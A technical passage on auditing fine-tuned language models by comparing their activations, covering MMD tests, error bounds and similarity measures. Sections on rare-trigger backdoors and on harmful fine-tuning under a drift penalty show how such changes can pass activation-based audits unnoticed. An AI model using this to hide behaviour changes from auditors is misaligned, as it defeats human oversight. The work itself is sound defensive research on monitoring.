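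Their most relevant experiment for an audit used activations from ResNet-50, an image classifier. They sorted the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by how much the classifier's confidence changed between the original images and a newer set called ImageNetV2, then divided the classes into ten groups. They used one group, with an average change of 0.186, to set the tolerance. With 150 samples, the test raised alarms at close to the intended 5% rate for groups with smaller changes, and more often for groups with larger ones. So in this classifier, distance between activations tracked a change in behaviour. But the experiment compared two sets of images in one unchanged network, whereas fine-tuning changes the network.

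Both papers assume independent data, and Zhou and colleagues leave dependent data to future work, so the observations must again be whole texts, not tokens. Liu and Gandy's proof also assumes that the two samples are independent of each other, which is false when both models run on the same texts. A natural adaptation is to resample whole texts and keep the two models' activations on each text together. This should also reduce the sampling error, but Liu and Gandy's theorem does not cover it.

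### A guarantee for any sample size

Gretton and colleagues prove a bound that avoids large-sample approximations. It limits the error in the estimated MMD for any two distributions and any kernel with values between 0 and $K$. For independent samples of $n$ activations per model and a Gaussian kernel, where $K=1$, it implies that with at least 95% probability

$$\lvert \text{MMD}_b - \text{MMD} \rvert \leq \frac{4}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{4\ln 40}{n}} \approx \frac{7.84}{\sqrt n}$$

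An auditor can turn this into an equivalence test by adding the error term to the measured distance and checking whether the total is below the tolerance. With 1,000 texts per model, the error term is 0.25. To certify a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor would need more than 600,000 texts per model, even if the measured distance were zero. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the least favourable distributions.

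### From distance to average behaviour

All these tests concern distances, but an auditor wants to know about behaviour. MMD does limit how far the average of a function can change. Suppose a function $f$ of the activation can be written as an inner product with the kernel's features, $f(x)=\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$. Its kernel norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is the length of the shortest vector $w$ for which this holds. The change in its average is then

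$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}f(y)-\mathbb{E}f(x)\bigr| = \bigl|\langle w,\ \bar\varphi_{\text{ft}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{ref}}\rangle\bigr| \leq \lVert f\rVert \cdot \text{MMD}$$

where $x$ is a reference activation and $y$ a fine-tuned one. The inequality holds because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths.

Suppose an auditor has a linear probe for refusal, which takes the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector $w$ of length 2. With the linear kernel, the probe's norm is 2 and the MMD is the distance between the two mean activations. If that distance is 0.05, the average probe score changed by at most 0.1. The auditor could also set a tolerance for the MMD by dividing the largest acceptable change in the average score by 2.

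The difficulty is that the behaviour itself rarely has a known kernel norm. Consider a function that is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. If it changes from 0 to 1 between two activations $a$ and $b$ at distance $r$, the same inequality gives a lower limit on its norm:

$$\lVert f\rVert \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{2-2k(a,b)}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{r}$$

The approximation applies to a Gaussian kernel when $r$ is much smaller than the bandwidth $\sigma$. With a bandwidth of 48, as in the earlier example with 1,152 features, the norm is at least 48 if the model refuses at one activation and complies at another 1 unit away. An MMD of 0.01 is then compatible with a change of 48 percentage points in the refusal rate, and perhaps more, because the norm may exceed 48.

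An abrupt step from 0 to 1 has no finite norm, because every function in a Gaussian kernel's function space is smooth. The probability of refusal may vary more smoothly, but the auditor would still need to know how it varies at activations that no audit input produced. A sample of activations gives a lower bound on the norm but no upper bound.

### When the later layers also change

The bound has a second gap, because it applies the same function to both models' activations. If the auditor measures at a middle layer, the function that turns those activations into behaviour consists of all the later layers, and fine-tuning usually changes these too. Write $f_{\text{ref}}$ and $f_{\text{ft}}$ for the two models' later layers. To keep the notation simple, let $x$ and $y$ stand for everything those layers receive, since attention also reads the activations of earlier tokens. The change in average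 behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ft}}(y)-\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ref}}(x) = \bigl[\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ref}}(y)-\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr]+\bigl[\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ft}}(y)-\mathbb{E}f_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr]$$

MMD bounds only the first bracket. The second, the effect of the changed layers on the same activations, can be arbitrarily large. If fine-tuning changed only layers 14 to 26, the activations after layer 13 would be identical on every text, so their MMD would be zero however much the two models' answers differed.

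An auditor with access to the weights can check which layers changed. If nothing after the measured layer changed, the second bracket is zero, but the first bracket still requires a known norm.

### A bound at the last layer

After the last layer, only a linear map remains. Let $h(x)$ now be the activation on input $x$ after the model's final normalisation step, and let $u_t$ be the output weights for token $t$. The token's score is $u_t^\top h(x)$. If fine-tuning left the output weights unchanged, the score on that input moves by

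$$\bigl|u_t^\top h_{\text{ft}}(x)-u_t^\top h_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr| \leq \lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the paired difference. With a weight norm of 2 and a paired difference of length 0.1, for example, the score changes by at most 0.2. If no token's weight norm exceeds 2, every score changes by at most 0.2, and each token's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{0.4}\approx 1.5$.

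An auditor can also use the bound to show that the model's top-scoring token stayed the same. Suppose the reference model scores token $a$ higher than token $b$ by 1, and the two tokens' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 3. The fine-tuned model can score $b$ higher than $a$ only if the paired difference is at least one third. The auditor can repeat this check for every competing token.

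If the output weights did change, the bound needs another term, $\lVert u_t^{\text{ft}}-u_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{ft}}(x)\rVert$. The auditor can compute this directly from the two models.

This guarantee needs no kernel and no assumption about how the texts were chosen, but it holds only for the inputs that the auditor ran. It also covers only one token at a time. Once the two models generate different tokens, their inputs differ, and a bound computed on the original text no longer applies.

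For ordinary fine-tunes, the bound may be too loose to help. Chopra's harmless fine-tunes moved late-layer activations by 20% to 28% of their length. A typical normalisation step gives a vector of 1,152 numbers a length of about 34, so a 25% difference would have length 8.5. With a weight norm of 1, this difference could change a token's score by up to 8.5, and a lead of 2.3 is enough to make one token ten times as likely as another. An auditor with both models' activations can compute the actual scores, so the bound is mainly useful when only the sizes of the paired differences are available.

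### Paired differences bound MMD, but not the reverse

Small paired differences guarantee a small Gaussian-kernel MMD. If the two models' activations on an input are $r$ apart, their kernel features differ by

$$\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\rVert = \sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}} \leq \frac{r}{\sigma}$$

The MMD is the length of the average feature difference, so it cannot exceed the average length of those differences. It is therefore at most the average paired difference divided by the bandwidth. If the average paired difference is 0.5 and the bandwidth is 48, the MMD is at most 0.0104.

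The MMD can be zero even when the model's behavior on individual requests has changed. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the last-layer activations of equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The MMD is then zero for every kernel. If the output weights are unchanged, a model that used to refuse only the harmful requests now answers them and refuses the harmless ones. Each token's average score is the same as before, as the bound on averages requires, but the harmful and harmless requests have swapped scores.

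### A trigger in one input per thousand

MMD can also be small because only a few inputs changed. Suppose a backdoor changes the activations on 0.1% of inputs and leaves all others exactly as they were. The unchanged inputs cancel, and with a Gaussian kernel the two models' mean embeddings of the triggered inputs are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so the earlier limit for a small share of changed inputs gives

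$$\text{MMD} \leq 0.001\sqrt2 \approx 0.0014$$

The audit sample may contain no triggered inputs. If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 contains none with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$. Then no measure computed on those inputs can reveal the backdoor, whether or not it uses pairing. The audit needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input.

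Even if triggered inputs are present, an MMD test may miss them. Gretton and colleagues give a threshold that is valid for any distribution, assuming independent samples of equal size $m$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{m}}\Bigl(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\Bigr)$$

With $K=1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $m=1{,}000$ texts per model, the threshold is 0.154, which is 109 times the largest MMD that the backdoor can produce. Lowering the threshold to that MMD, about 0.0014, would require about 12 million texts per model.

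Sharper tests need far fewer texts. In the example with 1,152 independent features, a permutation test at the median bandwidth would need roughly 26,000 texts per model to detect the backdoor half the time. This assumes the most conspicuous change, where all triggered activations move to a single distant point, and a subtler change would require more texts.

Running both models on the same texts makes a backdoor much easier to detect if it is the only change, because the paired activations then differ only on triggered inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, shifts nearly all activations, so a few triggered inputs contribute comparatively little to the MMD. Their individual paired differences may still stand out.

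An equivalence test doesn't solve this problem. Any tolerance above 0.0014 includes the backdoored model, so the model meets the test's definition of equivalence. With the tolerance of 0.18 calculated above for 200 texts per model, a model would count as equivalent even if fine-tuning completely changed its activations on 12% of inputs. Lowering the tolerance to exclude such models requires many more texts, and a rarer trigger requires a still lower tolerance.

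Choosing inputs that are more likely to contain the trigger is more effective than collecting more random ones. Raising the share of triggered inputs from 0.1% to 10% raises the upper bound on the MMD from 0.0014 to 0.14, but the auditor can only do this with some idea of what the trigger might be.

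## When activation distance and behaviour come apart

A backdoor with a rare trigger changes activations on few inputs, so the distance between the two models' activation distributions stays small. The distance can also be zero when behaviour has changed on every input, and it can be large when fine-tuning has made a model safer.

### Two activation states that change places

The earlier example of swapped activations is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose a layer has two features, and the later layers refuse a request when the activation is $(2,0)$ and help with it when the activation is $(0,1)$. Fine-tuning leaves the later layers alone but reverses which requests lead to which activation:

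| Prompts | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | $(2,0)$, refuses | $(0,1)$, helps |
| 100 benign | $(0,1)$, helps | $(2,0)$, refuses |

Across all 200 prompts, both models have 100 activations at each point, so every distance between the pooled distributions is zero. A permutation test gives a p-value of 1, because every shuffle produces a distance of at least zero.

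An auditor who looks at the harmful prompts alone gets a very different result:

| Measure | All prompts | Harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 2.24 |
| Squared Gram distance, per prompt | 0 | 17 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ | 0 | 1.84 |
| Average length of the paired difference | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The benign prompts give the same values as the harmful ones.

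Pairing activations by input reveals the change without grouping the prompts, provided that the auditor averages the lengths of the differences. The Activation Difference Lens would miss the change because it averages the difference vectors, and the shifts of $(-2,1)$ for harmful prompts and $(2,-1)$ for benign ones cancel. CKA would also miss it, because the two models' activations differ only in sign once the mean is subtracted.

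Grouping prompts reveals a change only if the groups separate the prompts that the change affects differently. If the reference model refused half of the harmful prompts and fine-tuning made it refuse the other half instead, the distributions on harmful prompts would also be identical. The auditor would then need finer groups, such as one for each type of harm.

The cancellation also depends on having equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. With 150 harmful prompts and 50 benign ones, the pooled means would be 1.12 apart and the squared MMD would be 0.46. Recomputing the distance with a different mix of prompts is an easy way to check for cancellation.

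Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact reversal, but a partial one is easier to imagine. Suppose the reference refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, and the fine-tuned model refuses 75% and 25%. Both refuse half of all prompts, so with the same two activation states every pooled distance is again zero, even though the fine-tuned model helps with five times as many harmful requests.

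### Harmful training with little drift

Paired distances can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples under a penalty that limited how far its activations could drift from those of the original model. A moderation model classified 12% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests as harmful at training step 120 and 59% at step 480, while the drift stayed near 35 between those steps. Training on a benign task without the penalty produced more drift.

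Activations can keep moving while their distance from the original model stays constant. Two activations can each lie 35 units from the original and almost 50 units from each other if they moved in perpendicular directions. The distance between the models' weights was no better a guide to behaviour. In a similar experiment, it fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Benign training moved the weights further, by more than 2.

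Lu and colleagues conclude that the size of the drift is decoupled from safety. Their experiment shows that a model can drift little and still behave unsafely. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tunes, where nothing limits the drift and it may well grow as behaviour changes. The comparison with benign training is also uneven, because only the harmful training included a penalty on drift.

The experiment measured the Euclidean distance between paired activations, averaged over layers, rather than MMD. Limiting the paired distance also limits the MMD, but with a paired distance of 35, the MMD can still change a lot unless the kernel's bandwidth is much larger than 35. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an MMD audit would have found.

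The average over layers may also hide a change in the layers that matter most. The model has 32 layers, so the average stays the same if drift rises by 31 in the last layer and falls by 1 in each of the others. Drift also depends on the inputs used to measure it, which Lu and colleagues don't specify. A change confined to harmful requests might barely affect drift measured on ordinary text.

### Anchoring the last layer on harmful prompts

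To address this, Lu and colleagues use a narrower constraint. Before fine-tuning, they record the original model's last-layer activation at the final token of each of eight harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, they penalise the squared distance between these recorded activations and the model's current activations on the same prompts.

Across four tasks with training data that were 10% harmful, the penalty reduced the average harmful score from 70.70 with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.68, while average task performance stayed at about 78. A single harmful prompt worked almost as well as eight. An earlier defence, designed to make a model resist internal drift, reduced the average harmful score only to 62.53.

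The score depended mostly on which layer was anchored. It was 76.8 with layer 2 anchored, 55.9 with layer 30 and 5.8 with layer 32, the last. Layers after an anchored layer can still change, but only the output map follows the last layer, as in the bound on token scores. Even two unconstrained layers were apparently enough to undo most of the protection.

The choice of inputs matters because the penalty acts directly on requests that the model should refuse. Lu and colleagues compared the last-layer activations of 200 prompts with those of a single anchor prompt, a question about making a bomb. The mean squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for benign ones. They infer that keeping the activations of one harmful prompt in place also constrains those of nearby prompts. This is plausible, but the benign prompts were sentences from film reviews and the harmful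 ones were mostly questions, so part of the gap may reflect the form of the text, and harmless questions would have been a better comparison.

The paper reports scores below 10 for every model and every share of harmful data, but its table shows 10.3 for Gemma with 30% harmful data, so the protection was slightly less complete than claimed.

These results support measuring the last layer on harmful prompts, though its activation at the final prompt token determines only the first token of the answer. The auditor should also use prompts from outside the training data, because a penalty on particular prompts may keep the distance small on those prompts but not on others.

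When Lu and colleagues added a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score was 3.2 without the trigger and 65.7 with it. An audit that used only harmful requests without the trigger would have found that the model almost always refused. Anchoring during training reduced the score with the trigger to 4.7, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't control how the supplier trained it.

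### Large drift from safety data

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that large drift need not be harmful. It describes a method for choosing safety examples (here, harmful requests paired with refusals) to mix into the training data for an ordinary task. The method favours examples whose refusal differs most from what the model would have answered.

To measure that difference, they average the activations of 100 refusals and of 100 harmful answers at each layer. These averages are the centres $C_{\text{refuse}}$ and $C_{\text{comply}}$. The refusal score of a request and answer with activation $h$ is

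$$s = \cos(h, C_{\text{refuse}}) - \cos(h, C_{\text{comply}})$$

averaged over layers. In one case, the request was for ways to deface Mount Rushmore. The model's own answer scored −0.10 and the refusal in the safety data scored 0.14, so the example ranked highly with a gap of 0.24.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe answer, averaged 59.23% with randomly chosen safety examples and 13.70% with examples chosen by their method. It was 20.24% with no safety examples, so much of the gap arises because the random examples made the model less safe. The researchers attribute this to poor-quality examples in BeaverTails, the data set they drew from. With Aegis, a cleaner data set, the rate was 7.50% with random examples and 4.31% with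 selected ones.

They then fine-tuned three models on the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples and measured drift on harmful prompts, defined as the distance between the average activations before and after fine-tuning, projected onto two directions. The method selects the highest-ranked examples to protect the model, but these generally produced more drift. An auditor who treated drift as damage would therefore probably have ranked the models in the wrong order. This is an inference, because the paper gives no attack success rate for the models trained on the lowest-ranked examples. The projection can also miss drift in other directions.

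Zhang and colleagues found that safer models generally also refused more harmless requests, so a large drift towards refusal may be a problem for users even if it makes the model safer.

A change in the refusal score is easier to interpret than the size of the drift, because its sign shows whether the model moved towards refusing or complying. In the example with two states, the score on harmful prompts would fall from 1 to −1. The average over harmful and benign prompts together would be zero in both models, so the auditor has to score the two groups separately. The auditor should also confirm that the two centres still correspond to refusing and complying in the fine-tuned model.

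### Testing the measures against behaviour

Researchers doubted similarity measures well before these experiments. In 2021, common measures gave conflicting results even on whether networks trained from different random seeds learned similar representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging a measure by whether it is sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and specific enough to ignore changes that don't.

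They compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate most, then takes a weighted average of the correlations.

PWCCA did badly on specificity. For two BERT models that differed only in random seed, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

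CKA did badly on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those in which activations varied least, until each measure showed more change than a new random seed would cause. To measure the effect of the deletions, they trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining activations. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA passed the random-seed threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions and accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes passed it after they had deleted about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

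CKA misses such changes because it squares the variances, so the largest dominate. Suppose the activations have variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in each of fifty others. Deleting the fifty removes a third of the total variance, but CKA between the original and altered activations is still 0.998. CORAL has the same weakness, since the squared change in the covariance matrix is only 0.5% of the matrix's squared norm. The squared Fréchet distance would show the loss clearly, at 33% of the total variance.

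Ding and colleagues then tested whether models whose activations differed more also differed more in accuracy. The table shows rank correlations for BERT models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first two rows use the sentiment classifier's accuracy, and the others use the model's own accuracy on unusual test data.

| What differed between models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
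|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, but all three nearly failed on the last two rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less there, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning is harder to account for together. The second explanation would be encouraging for auditors, who usually compare a model with its own parent and so only have to account for variation from fine-tuning.

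*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to 24 similarity measures and 14 network architectures for text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a measure correlates with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained on different data, such as data with correct or random labels. The last checks whether it rates layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

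No measure was consistently best. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was always in the top half. Measures that compare a summary statistic of each model's activations were among the weaker groups.

The correlation also depended on how behaviour was measured. For BERT models classifying film reviews, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities. Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so an auditor should compare answers prompt by prompt as well as overall scores.

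Rescaling also had a large effect. The benchmark's two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale both sets of activations to the same total size. The version without rescaling scored 0.86 at separating BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, and the version with rescaling scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect. The size of the activations evidently carried information that rescaling removed.

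Neither study tested MMD or a Gram distance, and both worked mainly with classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues also used only the last layer before the output, except in the test that compares layers. The results of both studies are a reason to test a measure before relying on it. An auditor can do this by fine-tuning some copies of the reference model to change the behaviour of concern and checking whether the distance separates them from the control fine-tunes.

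### Why similar activations can produce different behaviour

Later theoretical work by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), *Not all solutions are created equal*, explains why no measure of activations alone can show whether two networks behave the same way. The paper studies networks with two linear layers, which map an input $x$ to a hidden activation $W_1x$ and then to an output $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, can change the hidden activations but not the output, as with the rotations of the residual stream described earlier. For example, if one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another by 1 and then by 6, both compute $6x$, but their hidden activations differ by a factor of two. Networks with identical hidden activations can also produce different outputs. Changing the first network's second multiplier from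 3 to −3 reverses the sign of every output and leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden activations can vary widely without changing how it performs its task. They chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant, while the network still solves its task perfectly. Only networks that must tolerate random errors in their weights are much more constrained. The proofs cover linear networks, and simulations suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear ones. These results describe what is possible, but a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and is unlikely to rearrange its activations so freely.

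Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that similar representations must also be functionally similar, though not the other way round. This seems to contradict the previous paragraph because of how they define the terms. They count two representations as similar if each contains the same information about the input, and as functionally similar if ideal later layers could perform the task equally well with either.

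By these definitions, the two models in the example with two states are similar in both senses. Either model's activation shows whether a prompt is harmful. New later layers trained on the fine-tuned activations could refuse the right requests, but the fine-tuned model's actual later layers refuse the wrong ones. An auditor wants to know what the actual later layers do with the activations, and the theorem only concerns what later layers could do with them.

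### Differences that test accuracy misses

Activation distances have also revealed differences in behaviour that a standard test did not. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned 100 copies of one BERT model, differing only in random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to almost 60% on pairs with misleading word overlap, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Some models had apparently learned to label the second sentence as following from the first whenever it used the same words.

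These are the models in the third row of the table above. The distances Ding and colleagues computed on ordinary sentences correlated with accuracy on the misleading ones at 0.46 to 0.57. That is too weak to predict accuracy precisely, but ordinary test accuracy barely differed between the models.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference in the network's late layers. They took the ten models that did best on the misleading pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When both models came from the same group, the combined model classified ordinary sentences almost as well as before. When they came from different groups, accuracy dropped significantly, but only if more than three quarters of the layers came from the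 model supplying the early layers. CKA, also computed on ordinary sentences, separated the groups in the same late layers.

Brown and colleagues did not try to sort the models without already knowing which group each belonged to. The models were also relatively small, and they caution that larger ones have qualitatively different features. An auditor could use the distance to detect a change in the late layers, but not to tell that the model had started to rely on word overlap.

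Joining layers from the two models tests behaviour more directly than measuring a distance does. The auditor can feed the fine-tuned model's activations into the reference model's later layers and read the answers. In the example with two states, the combined model would help with the harmful requests and refuse the benign ones, even though every pooled distance was zero. The auditor has to join the layers without any adjustment in between, because a trained connection could learn to swap the two states back. This test covers only changes before the join, so the auditor also needs to feed the reference model's activations into the fine-tuned model's later layers.
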